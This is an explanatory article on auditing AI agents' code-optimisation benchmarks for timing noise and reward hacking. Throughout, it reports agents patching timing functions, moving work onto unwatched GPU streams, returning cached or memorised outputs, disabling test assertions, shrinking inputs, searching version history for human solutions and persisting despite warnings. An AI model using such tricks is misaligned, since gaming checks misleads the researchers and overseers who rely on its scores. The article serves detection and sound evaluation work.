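# Checking AI Agents' Runtime Benchmarks for Cheating and for Timing Noise

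## How an agent's program gets its recorded time, and two ways the time can mislead

A runtime benchmark for AI agents is a set of programming tasks on which faster programs earn higher scores. An agent here is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, running commands and editing files. It receives a working but slow program and tries to speed it up without changing what it computes. The benchmark's software then runs the submitted program and records how long it takes. Researchers treat these times as evidence of how well agents optimise code and publish rankings based on them.

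A recorded time can mislead in two ways. The agent may have lowered it without doing the work, or the machine may have been running something else during the timing. Auditing the agents' runs for cheating checks for the first problem, and timing the slowest results again on an otherwise idle machine checks for the second.

### From the task to the leaderboard

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 32 optimisation tasks from supercomputing competitions, most of them built on real scientific applications. In one task the program is SU2, which simulates air flowing past a wing section. The agent gets the source code, the scripts that build and start the program, and instructions on which files it may edit, what output the program must produce and which part of the work is timed. It then has eight hours to work on the task. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and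 its transcript is the full record of what the agent wrote, ran and saw. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also calls a transcript a "trace" or "trajectory".

The harness is the software that sets the task, runs the agent's program, checks its output and records its time. (Liu and colleagues use the word for the coding tool through which a model works.) During its run, the agent can call a public test any number of times. Each call rebuilds the current program, runs it on a couple of inputs, checks the output and, in most tasks, reports the speed. After the agent's run, a separate part of the harness, the verifier, rebuilds the submitted files and runs them on private inputs, typically four. These are holdout tests, meaning tests or workloads that count toward the score and that the agent never saw. For SU2, they include other air speeds and wing angles. Speed counts only if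 the output is correct. For example, an SU2 program scores zero if it stops before the simulation's 250th iteration or leaves out one of the five required snapshots of the flow.

The recorded time also depends on the choice of when to start and stop the clock. For GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, the clock covers the simulation but not compiling the code or preparing the input. For a text-generation task, it covers loading the language model, generating the text, saving the state to disk and resuming from that state in a fresh process. If an agent doubles the speed of one of these stages, the recorded time therefore falls only in proportion to that stage's share of the total.

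A program's running time can be measured as wall-clock time or CPU time. Wall-clock time, or elapsed time, is what a stopwatch next to the computer would show. CPU time is the time the processor spends executing the program. The Linux manual's *time(7)* page divides it into user time, spent on the program's own code, and system time, which the operating system spends on the program's behalf. The Linux *time* command reports elapsed, user and system time, and its manual page, *time(1)*, defines the share of the processor that a job got as user plus system time, divided by elapsed time. If a program needs one second of CPU time but has to split a single core equally with another job, it will take about two seconds of wall-clock time, and its share will be 50%. A program that keeps four cores busy for one second uses four seconds of CPU time, so its share is 400%.

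An optimisation benchmark would normally use wall-clock time because spreading work over several cores is a good way to make a program faster, and CPU time wouldn't show the speedup. However, wall-clock time also includes any waiting, whether or not the program caused it.

The harness then calculates the speedup by dividing the original program's runtime by the new program's runtime, so a program that goes from 10 seconds to 4 has a speedup of 2.5×. Some benchmarks also compare the agent's patch with a reference patch, which is a human expert's optimisation of the same code. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) divides the agent's speedup by the expert's, so an agent that achieves 1.2× where the expert achieved 5× scores 0.24. Others set a pass mark. In *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the agent's patch must reach 95% of the expert's performance.

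Accelerate Bench compares a correct program's runtime with the original program's, not with an expert's. If the original runs in time *B* and the new program in time *T*, the score is 1 − *T*/*B*, or zero if the new program is slower. A twofold speedup therefore scores 0.5, a tenfold speedup 0.9 and a hundredfold speedup 0.99. An agent's leaderboard score is its mean over the 32 tasks. The sixteen agents that Liu and colleagues compared scored between 25.5% and 67.4%.

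This formula limits how much one bad measurement can change the final score. Suppose an agent's honest program is twice as fast as the original, and a cheat would have recorded a hundredfold speedup. The cheat would add 0.49 on one task out of 32, or about 1.5 percentage points on the final score. If a busy machine made the honest program look no faster than the original, the agent would lose 0.5 on that task, or about 1.6 points. Other formulas can give a single task more weight. *SWE-fficiency* combines 498 tasks using a harmonic mean, a kind of average in which very low values dominate. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found that one task carried 33.6% of the weight in one submission's score.

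To see how accurate the recorded time is when nobody cheats, Liu and colleagues put the 32 unmodified programs through the verifier as if agents had submitted them. Every speedup should have been exactly 1, but the values ranged from 0.923 to 1.017, with a median of 0.999. One program appeared to be about 8% slower than an identical copy, even though the harness ran the two copies alternately in the same environment. Liu and colleagues also timed the final programs of one agent, GPT-6 Astra, a second time, and found that timing alone moved its overall score by roughly 1.5 points (the standard deviation). Astra's 47.2% on the leaderboard is two points below GPT-6.1 Sol's 49.2%, so their order is weak evidence that Sol is better.

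### Two faults, at opposite ends of the results

Cheating, or reward hacking, means raising the recorded score without performing the task as stated. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes an extreme case in which the task was to write fast code for a graphics processor. The model's program searched memory for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish. As a result, its output was correct and it seemed to run almost infinitely fast.

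Timing noise is variation in measured runtime that does not come from the program being measured. Much of it is interference, which comes from other work competing for the same machine.

These two faults tend to push the time in opposite directions. Interference usually adds time, because a neighbouring job can take the processor away from a program but can't reduce the work the program has to do. For this reason, the documentation for Python's *timeit*, a standard tool for timing short pieces of code, advises users to repeat a measurement several times and pay attention mainly to the lowest value, since the higher ones typically come from "other processes interfering with your timing accuracy". So it makes sense to look for interference in recorded times far above those of comparable programs, or far above the same program's other timings.

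An agent that games the timer does so to lower its recorded time, because lower times score better. Auditors therefore start with the fastest results, as Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) did in *PERFOPT-Bench*. They gave twelve tasks to seven combinations of model and coding tool. A few of the first results were far faster than ordinary optimisation could easily explain, so they read the transcripts to find out how the agents had got them. One agent had studied how the harness exercised the program, then shaped the code to fit those particular conditions. Cui and colleagues list seven shortcut cases, with raw speedups that include 107.9×, 110× and 492.8×. They discarded one result and re-evaluated the other six under a task description that ruled the shortcuts out, which gave speedups between 1.0× and 13.1×.

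That is good evidence that implausible speed is worth investigating. It is much weaker evidence about whether cheating also occurs at less extreme speeds, since an audit that starts from extreme results will mostly find extreme cheating. A shortcut that turned an honest 1.5× into 3× would have attracted less attention. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was not exhaustive and that a single expert reviewed the suspicious cases.

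Neither rule is strict, and exceptions to both are easy to find. One Accelerate Bench task requires solving a large system of equations, and three runs of GPT-6 Astra produced programs between 28.9 and 36.7 times faster than the original. Speedups of this size don't require a trick, though someone who saw only the times might well suspect one. The equations have a regular structure that allows a direct solution instead of the original's repeated approximation, and the rules let the agent replace the solver. Liu and colleagues wrote their own direct solver, which was 21 to 22 times faster than the original.

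An agent working on Palabos, a fluid-flow program, produced a version that took 11 minutes by default and 1.5 seconds with four threads (strands of work that can run at the same time). The default setting counted all 192 of the host machine's processors, far more than the task allotted. With this setting, the program would have been slow even on an idle machine, so the 11 minutes needn't have been caused by other jobs on the machine.

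Noise can also make an agent's program look better than it is. A speedup is a ratio, so interference that slows the original program inflates it. To test how little interference this takes, Liu and colleagues recalculated the rewards for an earlier set of 625 correct programs, adding 1% to every baseline time and leaving the agents' times unchanged. Fifty programs that had earned nothing now earned a reward. The rewards would have been tiny, but a benchmark that counted any program faster than the original as a success would have recorded fifty new successes.

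Both faults can affect the same result. If a program skips half its work while a busy server doubles its runtime, the recorded time looks ordinary. Reading transcripts takes expert time and an idle machine costs money, so it is sensible to start with the fastest and slowest results, but results in between can also be wrong.

### An invented comparison

Suppose two agents, A and B, each write 20 programs for the same task. The harness times each program once, on a server that also runs other people's jobs, and all 40 programs pass the output check.

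| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded times | sixteen at 1.0 s, one at 0.02 s, three at 6, 7 and 9 s | twenty at 1.2 s |
| Mean | 1.90 s | 1.20 s |
| Median | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |

B is clearly faster by the mean. A's 20 programs took 38.02 seconds in total, for a mean of 1.90 seconds, but three of them account for 22 of those seconds. A is faster by the median, the middle value when the times are sorted. A's median would still be 1.0 second if the three slow programs had taken 60, 70 and 90 seconds.

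The fastest result barely affects either figure. Replacing 0.02 with 1.0 raises A's mean only from 1.90 to 1.95. But many benchmarks average speedups rather than times, and the fastest result affects that average much more. Whatever the original program's runtime was, the 0.02-second program has fifty times the speedup of a 1.0-second program. A's mean speedup is about four times B's, and that one program contributes three quarters of A's total. So the same forty runtimes can favour B or A, by a little or by a lot, depending on the summary and how much weight it gives to four unusual results.

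Choosing a different average can't show whether those four results are genuine. A may have found a far better algorithm for the 0.02-second program, or the program may return a stored answer. The three slow programs may have a real flaw, like the thread setting in Palabos, or another job may have been slowing the server. Each program was timed only once, so there is no second measurement for comparison. B's uniform column of 1.2s could be misleading too. A steady load on the server would have lengthened all twenty of B's timings by a similar amount, and a shortcut common to all twenty programs would leave no outlier.

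Before anyone relies on either the mean or the median, someone has to read the code and transcript of A's fastest program to find out what it does. Someone also has to time A's three slowest programs again on an idle machine, or quiet box, which runs nothing but the measurement. This is a rerun of the existing programs without the agent, because a new run would produce a new program and answer a different question. Finally, some unremarkable results from both agents, chosen at random, should go through the same checks. These control results are the only way to learn whether the 1.0s and 1.2s are more trustworthy than the times that looked odd.

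## What counts as cheating on a timed task

Auditors have to decide what counts as cheating before they can look for it in a transcript, and benchmark designers don't all define it the same way. A workable definition has two conditions: the recorded score does not come from doing the task as stated, and the agent's own actions caused this.

Neither condition is enough alone. If the harness stops its clock too early for every program, all the recorded times are wrong, but no agent has cheated. An agent might also edit a test file during its run, which may break a rule, but then submit a correct, fast program whose recorded time is accurate. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a study in which some agents worked under a written policy against reward hacking, counts tampering with tests as hacking even if the final answer is correct. That definition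 makes sense for testing whether agents obey a policy, but someone deciding which runtimes to trust needs to know whether the tampering affected the score.

Other definitions refer to what the designers intended. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, "solving the task in a way that subverts the validity of the measurement". "Unintended" is too broad for optimisation tasks, where the goal is to find a faster method and the best one may be one that the designers never thought of. The agent also can't see the designers' intentions, only the task description. The description doesn't have to list every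 forbidden trick, though, since "Make this program faster" already rules out tampering with the clock.

Hamin and Edelman also count it as cheating when a model obtains the answer. On a coding benchmark, for example, they found models looking up newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix. On a timed task, an agent could copy an expert's published optimisation. The program would be correct and its recorded time accurate, so timing it again would not reveal the copying. But if the task was to work out the optimisation, the agent didn't do it, and the time is not evidence of how well it optimises code.

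### The clock, the work, the check and the input

A cheat on a timed task can corrupt the clock, the work the program does, the check on its output, or the input. Many cheats corrupt more than one.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an early case of programs evading the timer. They trained a language model to write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, and rewarded it for speed. The tasks came from KernelBench, a set of 250 calculations with reference code. A graphics processor takes its work from queues called streams and can work through several at once, but KernelBench's timer measured only the main stream, so it could stop while a calculation on another stream was still running. Of the 250 generated kernels, 82 exploited this loophole, and the apparent overall speedup was 18-fold, although the calculations themselves were no faster.

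The output check didn't catch this because it ran later, when, as *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) explains, the delayed calculation may have finished. Li and colleagues concluded that better prompts alone wouldn't solve the problem, so they made the timer wait for every stream. With this and other safeguards, the finished system had a mean speedup of 3.12× and a median of 1.42×. The 82 kernels are poor evidence of how often current agents cheat, because they came from a model that was still in training, on a harness with a loophole that has a known fix, but they do show how far a single loophole can distort an average.

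An agent can also tamper with the timer. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) summarises tests by METR in which the model o3 had to reduce the runtime of an operation on a graphics processor. In 5 of 24 attempts (21%), o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded a minimal runtime. Across all of METR's tasks, about 1% of attempts involved reward hacking. With only 24 attempts, the true rate on this task could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 42%.

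Other programs skip the work or do it when the clock isn't running. Some of Li and colleagues' kernels returned an object that looked like a result but held only the inputs, and did the calculation when the correctness check tried to read the answer, after the timing had ended. Other kernels stored their results and returned them whenever a new input occupied the same place in memory as an old one. The stored answers were wrong for the new inputs, but the check allowed small differences, so a few of them passed.

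Whether skipping work is cheating can depend on the task. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists programs that call the original operation and pass its output through a custom kernel that only copies it, or that define a custom kernel and never use it. These are fakes because the task was to write a new kernel. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, also treats calling an existing library to do the calculation as a loophole. If the only stated goal were speed, calling a faster library would be a sensible optimisation.

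An agent can corrupt the check by editing the tests or finding out the expected answer. Hamin and Edelman found agents that had turned off a test's assertions, the lines that compare a program's output with the correct result. On a timed task, this would let a program that is fast because it is wrong count as correct. The kernel program that METR caught copying the scoring code's own answer corrupted both the check and the clock, since it also stopped the timer from waiting.

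A program can cheat by shrinking its input, because less data takes less time to process. Some of Li and colleagues' kernels reduced settings such as the batch size, the number of examples processed at once. *CANN Bench* also lists programs that recognise a known test case and return a memorised output.

*RealisticTritonBench* sorts these tricks into three groups instead: running work concurrently to escape the timer, storing results, and manipulating the environment. *AI Finds A Way* separates flawed scoring rules from environments with too few constraints, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Knowing what a cheat corrupted is more useful to an auditor, because that determines which evidence can expose it. For example, a second, independent clock would catch a program that had patched the first clock, but not one that had shrunk its input, because that program's runtime really is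 short.

### Whether the agent has to know

The two conditions leave out what the agent knew. Some people would call a shortcut cheating only if someone had told the agent the rule, or only if the agent understood that it was taking a shortcut.

One reason to require a stated rule is fairness. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* doesn't count reading the test files as hacking, because its policy didn't prohibit it. Clear rules also make results comparable. If one agent assumes it may store results between calls and another assumes it may not, their programs are doing different tasks. For this reason, Hamin and Edelman recommend putting clear rules in the prompt, and *CANN Bench* includes rules against hacking in its specification.

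But nobody can write down every trick beforehand. Li and colleagues say they could discover these behaviours only during training. An agent may also ignore a rule it has been given. A participant in a one-week research sprint run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, gave o3 a METR task that involved speeding up a training program. An AI judge found reward hacking in all ten runs. Telling o3 explicitly that it must do the training and must not copy a reference model didn't reduce the hacking. Adding a warning that any attempt to cheat would mean disqualification reduced it to three runs out of ten. The samples are small and come from one model on one task, but a missing rule doesn't seem to have caused the hacking.

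The argument for requiring understanding is that people ordinarily call something cheating only if the person knows they are breaking a rule. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives the example of a child playing Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a larger disk must never sit on a smaller one. A child who has heard the rule may still break it by mistake, and few people would call that cheating. The paper argues that models usually do know they are breaking the rules. Some acknowledge the rules in their written reasoning and dismiss legitimate alternatives before breaking the rules, and a model that has used a hack once almost always does so again. Repetition is the weaker evidence, since a model that misunderstood the rules would also repeat its mistake.

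*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and two AI judges agreed that 681 runs contained reward hacking. In 404 of them (59.3%), the agent's writing identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid, including 291 in which the agent recognised the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy. In the other 277 runs, the agent expressed at most a general concern about whether its method would work on new data. A definition of cheating that required clear understanding would exclude those 277 runs, though their scores were just as misleading.

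It is also hard to tell from a transcript whether an agent understood that it was cheating. *Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that three widely used coding tools, Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity, don't release the model's reasoning. If an agent's visible messages never mention a shortcut, the agent may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it and not said so. And because training reinforces whatever raises the reward, the model in a case like CUDA-L1 could have learned to use extra streams without understanding that they made the timing wrong.

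If the two conditions hold, an auditor should discard the time from a runtime comparison, whatever the agent knew. This rule also covers honest mistakes. Suppose a program accidentally skips the last row of a table and the check doesn't detect it. The program is slightly faster because it does less work, and the agent's code is the cause. Most people would call this a bug, and an auditor can reasonably record it as one, but the time is still invalid. The audit record should also include what the agent had been told and what it appeared to understand, because both matter a great deal for judging whether the agent is honest.

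### Overfitting, specialisation and faulty tasks

Overfitting can also look like cheating in a table of results. It means tuning a program so closely to the known inputs that it does worse on others. An agent might try fifty ways of dividing up the data and keep the one that is fastest on the two public inputs. If the program still does the whole calculation, its recorded times on those inputs are real, but they overstate its speed in general, which holdout tests can reveal. Overfitting becomes cheating when the program is fast on the known inputs because it skips the calculation.

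Permitted specialisation relies on facts that the task guarantees. In Omokage, agents rewrote 30 ordinary programs to run on a graphics processor, and Zhang and colleagues compared the results with a calculated hardware limit. One program simulates a process in 239 time steps. Eight solutions replaced all the steps with one mathematical transform, which takes the same amount of computation for any number of steps. This shortcut is valid for any input because the quantities it relies on are constants in the program. Another solution used 16-bit integers where the values were small enough and switched to 32-bit integers otherwise.

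Zhang and colleagues recorded two other shortcuts as reward hacking. In one task, the program had to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The random test networks contained so many zero-length links that every shortest distance was zero. Four models exploited this and beat the calculated limit by factors of 24 to 78. In the other task, the program had to solve a system of equations. The task description said that the equations were strictly diagonally dominant, meaning that in each one a single coefficient outweighs all the others together. Five models replaced the original direct method with repeated approximation, which works well on such equations but slows down or fails on others. They beat the limit by factors of up to 54.

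The network programs should count as cheating if they would return zeros for any network, and as overfitted if they would still find the right distances in a different network, but more slowly. It is harder to accept that the equation solvers cheated, because the agents used a fact from the task description and produced correct answers. Zhang and colleagues accepted a similar change from a direct to an approximate method in another program, where the structure of the equations also guaranteed that the method would work.

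Either way, they were sensible to replace the networks with measured internet delays and the special equations with general ones, then run all the agents again. Only one of the new solutions to either task beat the limit, and it did so by using lower-precision arithmetic. If several models independently find the same shortcut, and the task description almost states it, changing the task is more useful than arguing about who is to blame.

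A task can also be defective in more basic ways. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that measures whether agents can add features to existing software, not how fast the software runs. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as potentially broken. AI agents and a researcher then examined the tasks more closely and judged 200 (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. Experienced software engineers, five per task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so their count excludes any broken tasks that the filter missed.

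The faults fell into four main categories, which affect the scores differently. Three of them can make an honest agent lose points for doing what it was asked. Overly strict tests check for details that the prompt never mentioned, so they reject correct programs. Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests then enforce. Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

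The remaining category, tests with low coverage, can give an agent points it didn't earn by letting an incomplete program pass. The engineers chose this label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. In a timed benchmark, such tests would reward a program for skipping the untested work. One agent might skip it because it forgot, and another because it had read the tests and knew the work wouldn't be checked. Their programs could be identical, and a reviewer might be able to tell the two cases apart only from the transcripts. Tests that covered the skipped work would remove the undeserved credit in both cases.

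### Cases near the line

Lower numerical precision is probably the most common point of disagreement in work on graphics processors. These processors have specialised units for short number formats, with peak speeds 15 to 30 times that of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on the hardware that Zhang and colleagues used. But a 16-bit floating-point number holds only about three significant decimal digits, compared with about seven for a 32-bit number. A program can take 32-bit inputs, calculate in 16 bits and convert the answer back to 32 bits, and the result may well pass a check that allows an error of 1%.

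In Omokage, 66 correct solutions beat the calculated limit by using shorter number formats for part of the work, and Zhang and colleagues allowed them all. The task rules permitted any arithmetic, and the harness compared floating-point results with a more precise reference. Many of the programs recovered the lost accuracy, for example by splitting each number into a high part and a low part. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), by contrast, reports that its most common exploit is calculating in lower precision and converting back. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compares submissions with a baseline that itself uses a shorter format, which removes much of the benefit of just switching formats. Its AI judges also check whether a program's conversions preserve the required precision.

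These policies are compatible if they apply to different tasks. If a task limits the error in the result, any arithmetic that stays within the limit is acceptable. If it requires 32-bit arithmetic throughout, a 16-bit calculation fails the task, however accurate the result. Judging an agent that uses lower precision is harder when the task states no precision and the check is loose. It would be harsh to accuse the agent of cheating, but it would also be wrong to conclude that its program is a better implementation of the same calculation. A fair comparison would require both programs to meet the same accuracy limit.

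A different kind of borderline case arose when agents had to rebuild Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. The agents could see one set of tests but were scored on a holdout set, for correctness rather than speed. Some agents wrote code that detected a particular test input and returned the expected output, occasionally even after being told not to cheat. Others wrote code that branched on the structure of the tests but stored no answers, and each branch contained working code that could handle many variants of the same test. The agents' solutions fell at almost every point between obvious cheating and obviously honest work.

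Stored answers clearly meet both conditions of the definition. The branching code is harder to classify because it does convert some documents. In a timed task, a fast route for common inputs is ordinary good practice as long as a slower general route handles documents that fit none of the branches. Without the general route, the program does only part of the task, and it may be fast because it skips the rest. Two careful auditors could disagree about how much a program can skip and still count as doing the task. Scoring on holdout tests makes this disagreement less important, since code that works only on the visible tests scores poorly. When the agents learned that a holdout set existed, their scores on the visible tests tended to fall and their holdout scores rose.

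In the last case, an agent spoiled an environment by accident. For *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* (2026), Endoh had Claude Code write a small version of the version-control program Git in 13 languages, two of them both with and without an added type checker. In each run, Claude Code was told to read a specification, implement it and make sure that a test script passed. Only three of the 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. Endoh noted that both languages have unusual concepts that might make them harder for an AI, but said the pattern could be a coincidence.

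The Rust failures had another cause. One of the tests looked for the program in the wrong folder, which had no program in it. An agent working in Go noticed the problem and fixed it by creating a link from that location to its own program. The link stayed in place, so from then on that test ran the first Go program, whatever language was being tested. The failed Rust programs had gone through the test before the link existed, and they passed when run properly. In the log of one of the failures, the agent had correctly complained that the tests were wrong, but Endoh took this for a hallucination.

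In all the later runs, that test never ran the agent's program, so its result didn't reflect the agent's work. The agents in those runs had done nothing to cause this. The Go agent had changed the environment, but the test it repaired ran its own working program, so its result was genuine. The later results were invalid even though no agent had cheated. In a timed benchmark, the same link would have caused the Go program's runtime to be recorded for every later language. An auditor reading the later transcripts one at a time could easily miss the cause, because the command that created the link was in a different run's transcript.

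## Finding cheating by reading code, logs and transcripts

In Endoh's experiment, the transcripts of the runs spoiled by the misplaced link did not reveal it, but a log of opened files would have. Some cheating is visible only in the submitted code or in an impossibly short runtime. Inspectors therefore check several kinds of record, usually starting with the easiest.

The auditor first chooses whether to inspect all the runs, the fastest ones, or a random sample, then compares the recorded times with the shortest time the hardware allows. The auditor next reads the submitted code, the transcript, and any logs of file access, in that order. Software and AI models can do much of this reading, but a person should decide cases where the evidence conflicts, because a mistake could discard a valid result or keep a false one.

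### Choosing the runs

Inspecting every run takes a lot of time. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), an audit for the security company Dreadnode, covered 1,518 runs in which agents tried to solve hacking puzzles. The transcripts averaged about 111 messages and 56 tool calls. A person spending ten minutes on each would need more than 250 hours, so an AI model read them first.

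Starting with the fastest results takes much less work, but like any search that starts from suspicious signs, it can't show how common cheating is. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts, including 103 in which agents cheated without being prompted to. METR found the cheating by looking for odd scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and "fast path", and using AI classifiers. People then reviewed each case. METR warns that the numbers don't measure how often agents cheat.

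The dataset also includes 8,229 unchecked transcripts that METR presumed to be harmless. Based on the transcripts that people did review, METR expects about 6% of these labels to be wrong. That would be roughly 490 transcripts, several times the number of confirmed cases, though they may not all involve cheating. An estimate like this requires reviewing a random sample of ordinary-looking runs.

Auditors can also use sudden changes in scores to decide where to look. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes a training run at Poolside, a company that builds coding models. Over one weekend, its Laguna M.1 model rose 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, to about 64%, which would have put it ahead of much bigger models at the top of the leaderboard. Better programming ability should have raised its scores on other benchmarks too, but those didn't jump, so the team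 suspected reward hacking.

The cause was the version history in the project files that the agents received. It included later changes, among them the human solution to the task, and the agents had searched it. Poolside removed the later history, but further reading showed that some agents tried to download the project from GitHub or looked for the solution in web archives and packaged releases of the software. Some cases were harder to judge. One agent, asked to reproduce an image-rendering program, found a similar program on its author's website and drew on it without copying it. Programmers often do this, and Adams and colleagues didn't think they could simply dismiss it as cheating.

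Other models use the same loophole. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a check by the company Datacurve that attributed 18% to 25% of Claude Opus passes on SWE-Bench Pro to searches of the version history. On a timed benchmark such as GSO, an agent could copy the human expert's optimisation from a later version of the project in the same way, and only the transcript or logs would reveal the copying.

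### Comparing the time with what the hardware allows

Simple arithmetic can show that some recorded times are impossible. For example, a program that adds up four billion four-byte numbers must read 16 gigabytes. NVIDIA's B200 graphics processor can read its memory at up to 8 terabytes (8,000 gigabytes) per second, which is its memory bandwidth. Reading the numbers therefore takes at least 16 / 8,000 = 0.002 seconds, or 2 milliseconds.

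If the harness records 0.5 milliseconds, the memory would have had to deliver 32 terabytes per second, four times its maximum. Either the program didn't read all the numbers or the clock was wrong. The processor's cache, a store of recently used data, is faster than main memory but far too small to hold 16 gigabytes.

*SOL-ExecBench*, NVIDIA's set of 235 kernel-writing tasks taken from 124 AI models, calculates such a limit for every task. A tool called SOLAR counts the arithmetic operations and the bytes that the task requires, then applies this formula, in which SOL stands for "speed of light":

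T_SOL = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes / memory bandwidth)

The formula takes the larger of the two times because a processor can calculate and move data at once, so the slower activity sets the limit. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the kernel has to move about 126 megabytes, which takes at least 0.016 milliseconds at 8 terabytes per second. It also has to do 427 operations per byte, or about 54 billion in total. SOLAR calculates a limit of 0.06 milliseconds for this task, which is set by the arithmetic because it takes longer than moving the data.

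The benchmark then scores a kernel by how much of the distance to the limit it has covered. If the kernel takes time T_k and the baseline program takes T_b, the score is:

S = 1 / (1 + (T_k − T_SOL) / (T_b − T_SOL))

With a limit of 50 and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. A recorded time of 40 would score 1.25, above the intended maximum of 1. NVIDIA's team treats any time below the limit as a reason to review both the submission and the limit.

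The limit needs reviewing because it can be wrong. SOLAR calculates it from the sizes of the inputs, not their values, so a table full of zeros gets the same limit as a table of measurements of the same size. A program that doesn't cheat might beat the limit by using a regular pattern in the data. Shorter number formats can also reduce the work below the amount assumed in the calculation, as they did in Omokage.

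But running slower than the limit is no evidence that a kernel is honest. With the same limit of 50, an honest kernel might take 80, and a version that skipped a quarter of the work might take 60, which is still above the limit. There is usually room for this kind of cheating, since the median score of the agents' accepted kernels was 0.732, which means that about 37% of the distance between the baseline and the limit remained. A physical limit is therefore good at catching a program that stops the clock or skips nearly all of its work, but poor at catching one that skips a smaller part.

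### Checking the submitted code

An early public case of false speedups involved the Japanese company Sakana AI. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write kernels, and reported very large speedups. Sakana published the kernels along with their times, so programmers outside the company could test some of them, and they found that the reported speedups were wrong. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code, which in some cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check.

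SOL-ExecBench, which came later, checks programs while they run and also has an AI judge read their code. At runtime, the harness checks before and after each run that the timing functions are still at their original memory addresses, which exposes a program that has replaced them. It counts active threads and makes the processor finish all outstanding work, so that a calculation can't continue after the clock stops. It rejects objects that only stand in for a result. It also copies the inputs to a new memory address for every timed repetition, so that a program can't recognise an old input by its address and return a stored answer.

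The judge reads every submission before it runs, looking for patterns that are too varied for a fixed rule to catch, such as reading files without authorisation. A person then reviews any solution that might become a new baseline.

NVIDIA's team tested these defences on its own system of AI agents. Several agents worked on each task in rounds, and later rounds could build on any valid solution from earlier ones. The harness and the judge rejected 589 of roughly 4,060 submissions (14.5%).

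| Exploit | What the program did | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision downgrade | Calculated in a shorter number format and converted the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Monkey patching | Replaced a timing function | 134 | 3.3% |
| Stream injection | Moved work to a queue that the timer didn't watch | 100 | 2.5% |
| Reuse of cached output | Stored a correct result and returned it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
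| Other exploits | Hid work in parallel tasks or threads, or stopped calculating after the first correctness check | 29 | 0.7% |

(The last row is what remains of the 589 after the four named types.)

The largest category, the 259 kernels rejected for using lower precision, is also the most debatable. SOL-ExecBench allows lower precision if the input and output formats match and the result stays within a tight error limit, so some of these kernels might have passed under a looser limit. Excluding them, the harness and judge rejected 330 submissions, or about 8%. Nearly all of these tampered with the clock, kept work out of the measured time or returned stored results, and such methods are hard to defend under any reading of the task. The figures cover one system of agents and include only the cheating that the defences caught.

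Correctness tests can miss many reward hacks on ordinary software. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, report that for the model with the highest rate, up to 30% of attempts at GSO's tasks were reward hacks that the correctness tests had missed. They added HackDetector, an AI judge that works from a written list of criteria. In December 2025, Shetty and colleagues published the benchmark's logs and transcripts, so outsiders can check a verdict.

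### How AI judges read transcripts

An AI judge receives a transcript and written instructions on what to look for. *RH-Detect* (2026) prompts the judge to explain its reasoning and then give a number from 0 to 100. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) numbers every command in the transcript and requires the judge to list the commands that carried out the hack, or return an empty list if there were none. A person can go straight to those commands and check whether the judge was right.

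METR splits each transcript into chunks and repeats the first five messages in every chunk, so the judge always has the task description. METR asks the judge for a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. Chunks make long transcripts manageable, but a cheat that is prepared in one chunk and takes effect in another could look legitimate in both.

The instructions also determine what the judge counts as cheating. The RH-Detect prompt includes flattering an evaluator and deliberately performing badly, neither of which would make a program look faster. Under that prompt, the judge estimates how likely the user is to want the transcript flagged, which isn't quite the same as how likely the agent is to have cheated. *Aligning Autoresearch* limits the judge to actions that raise the score by violating the task's intent. Two judges with different instructions could therefore give different verdicts on the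 same transcript without either misreading it.

To measure a judge's errors, researchers need transcripts that people have labelled. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems on which cheating was easy and compared an AI judge with human reviewers. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases. METR's measurements on MALT are more informative about difficult cases. When METR set the judges so that they wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, the best one caught 87% of the reward hacking. That estimate is imprecise because MALT contains few examples of reward hacking.

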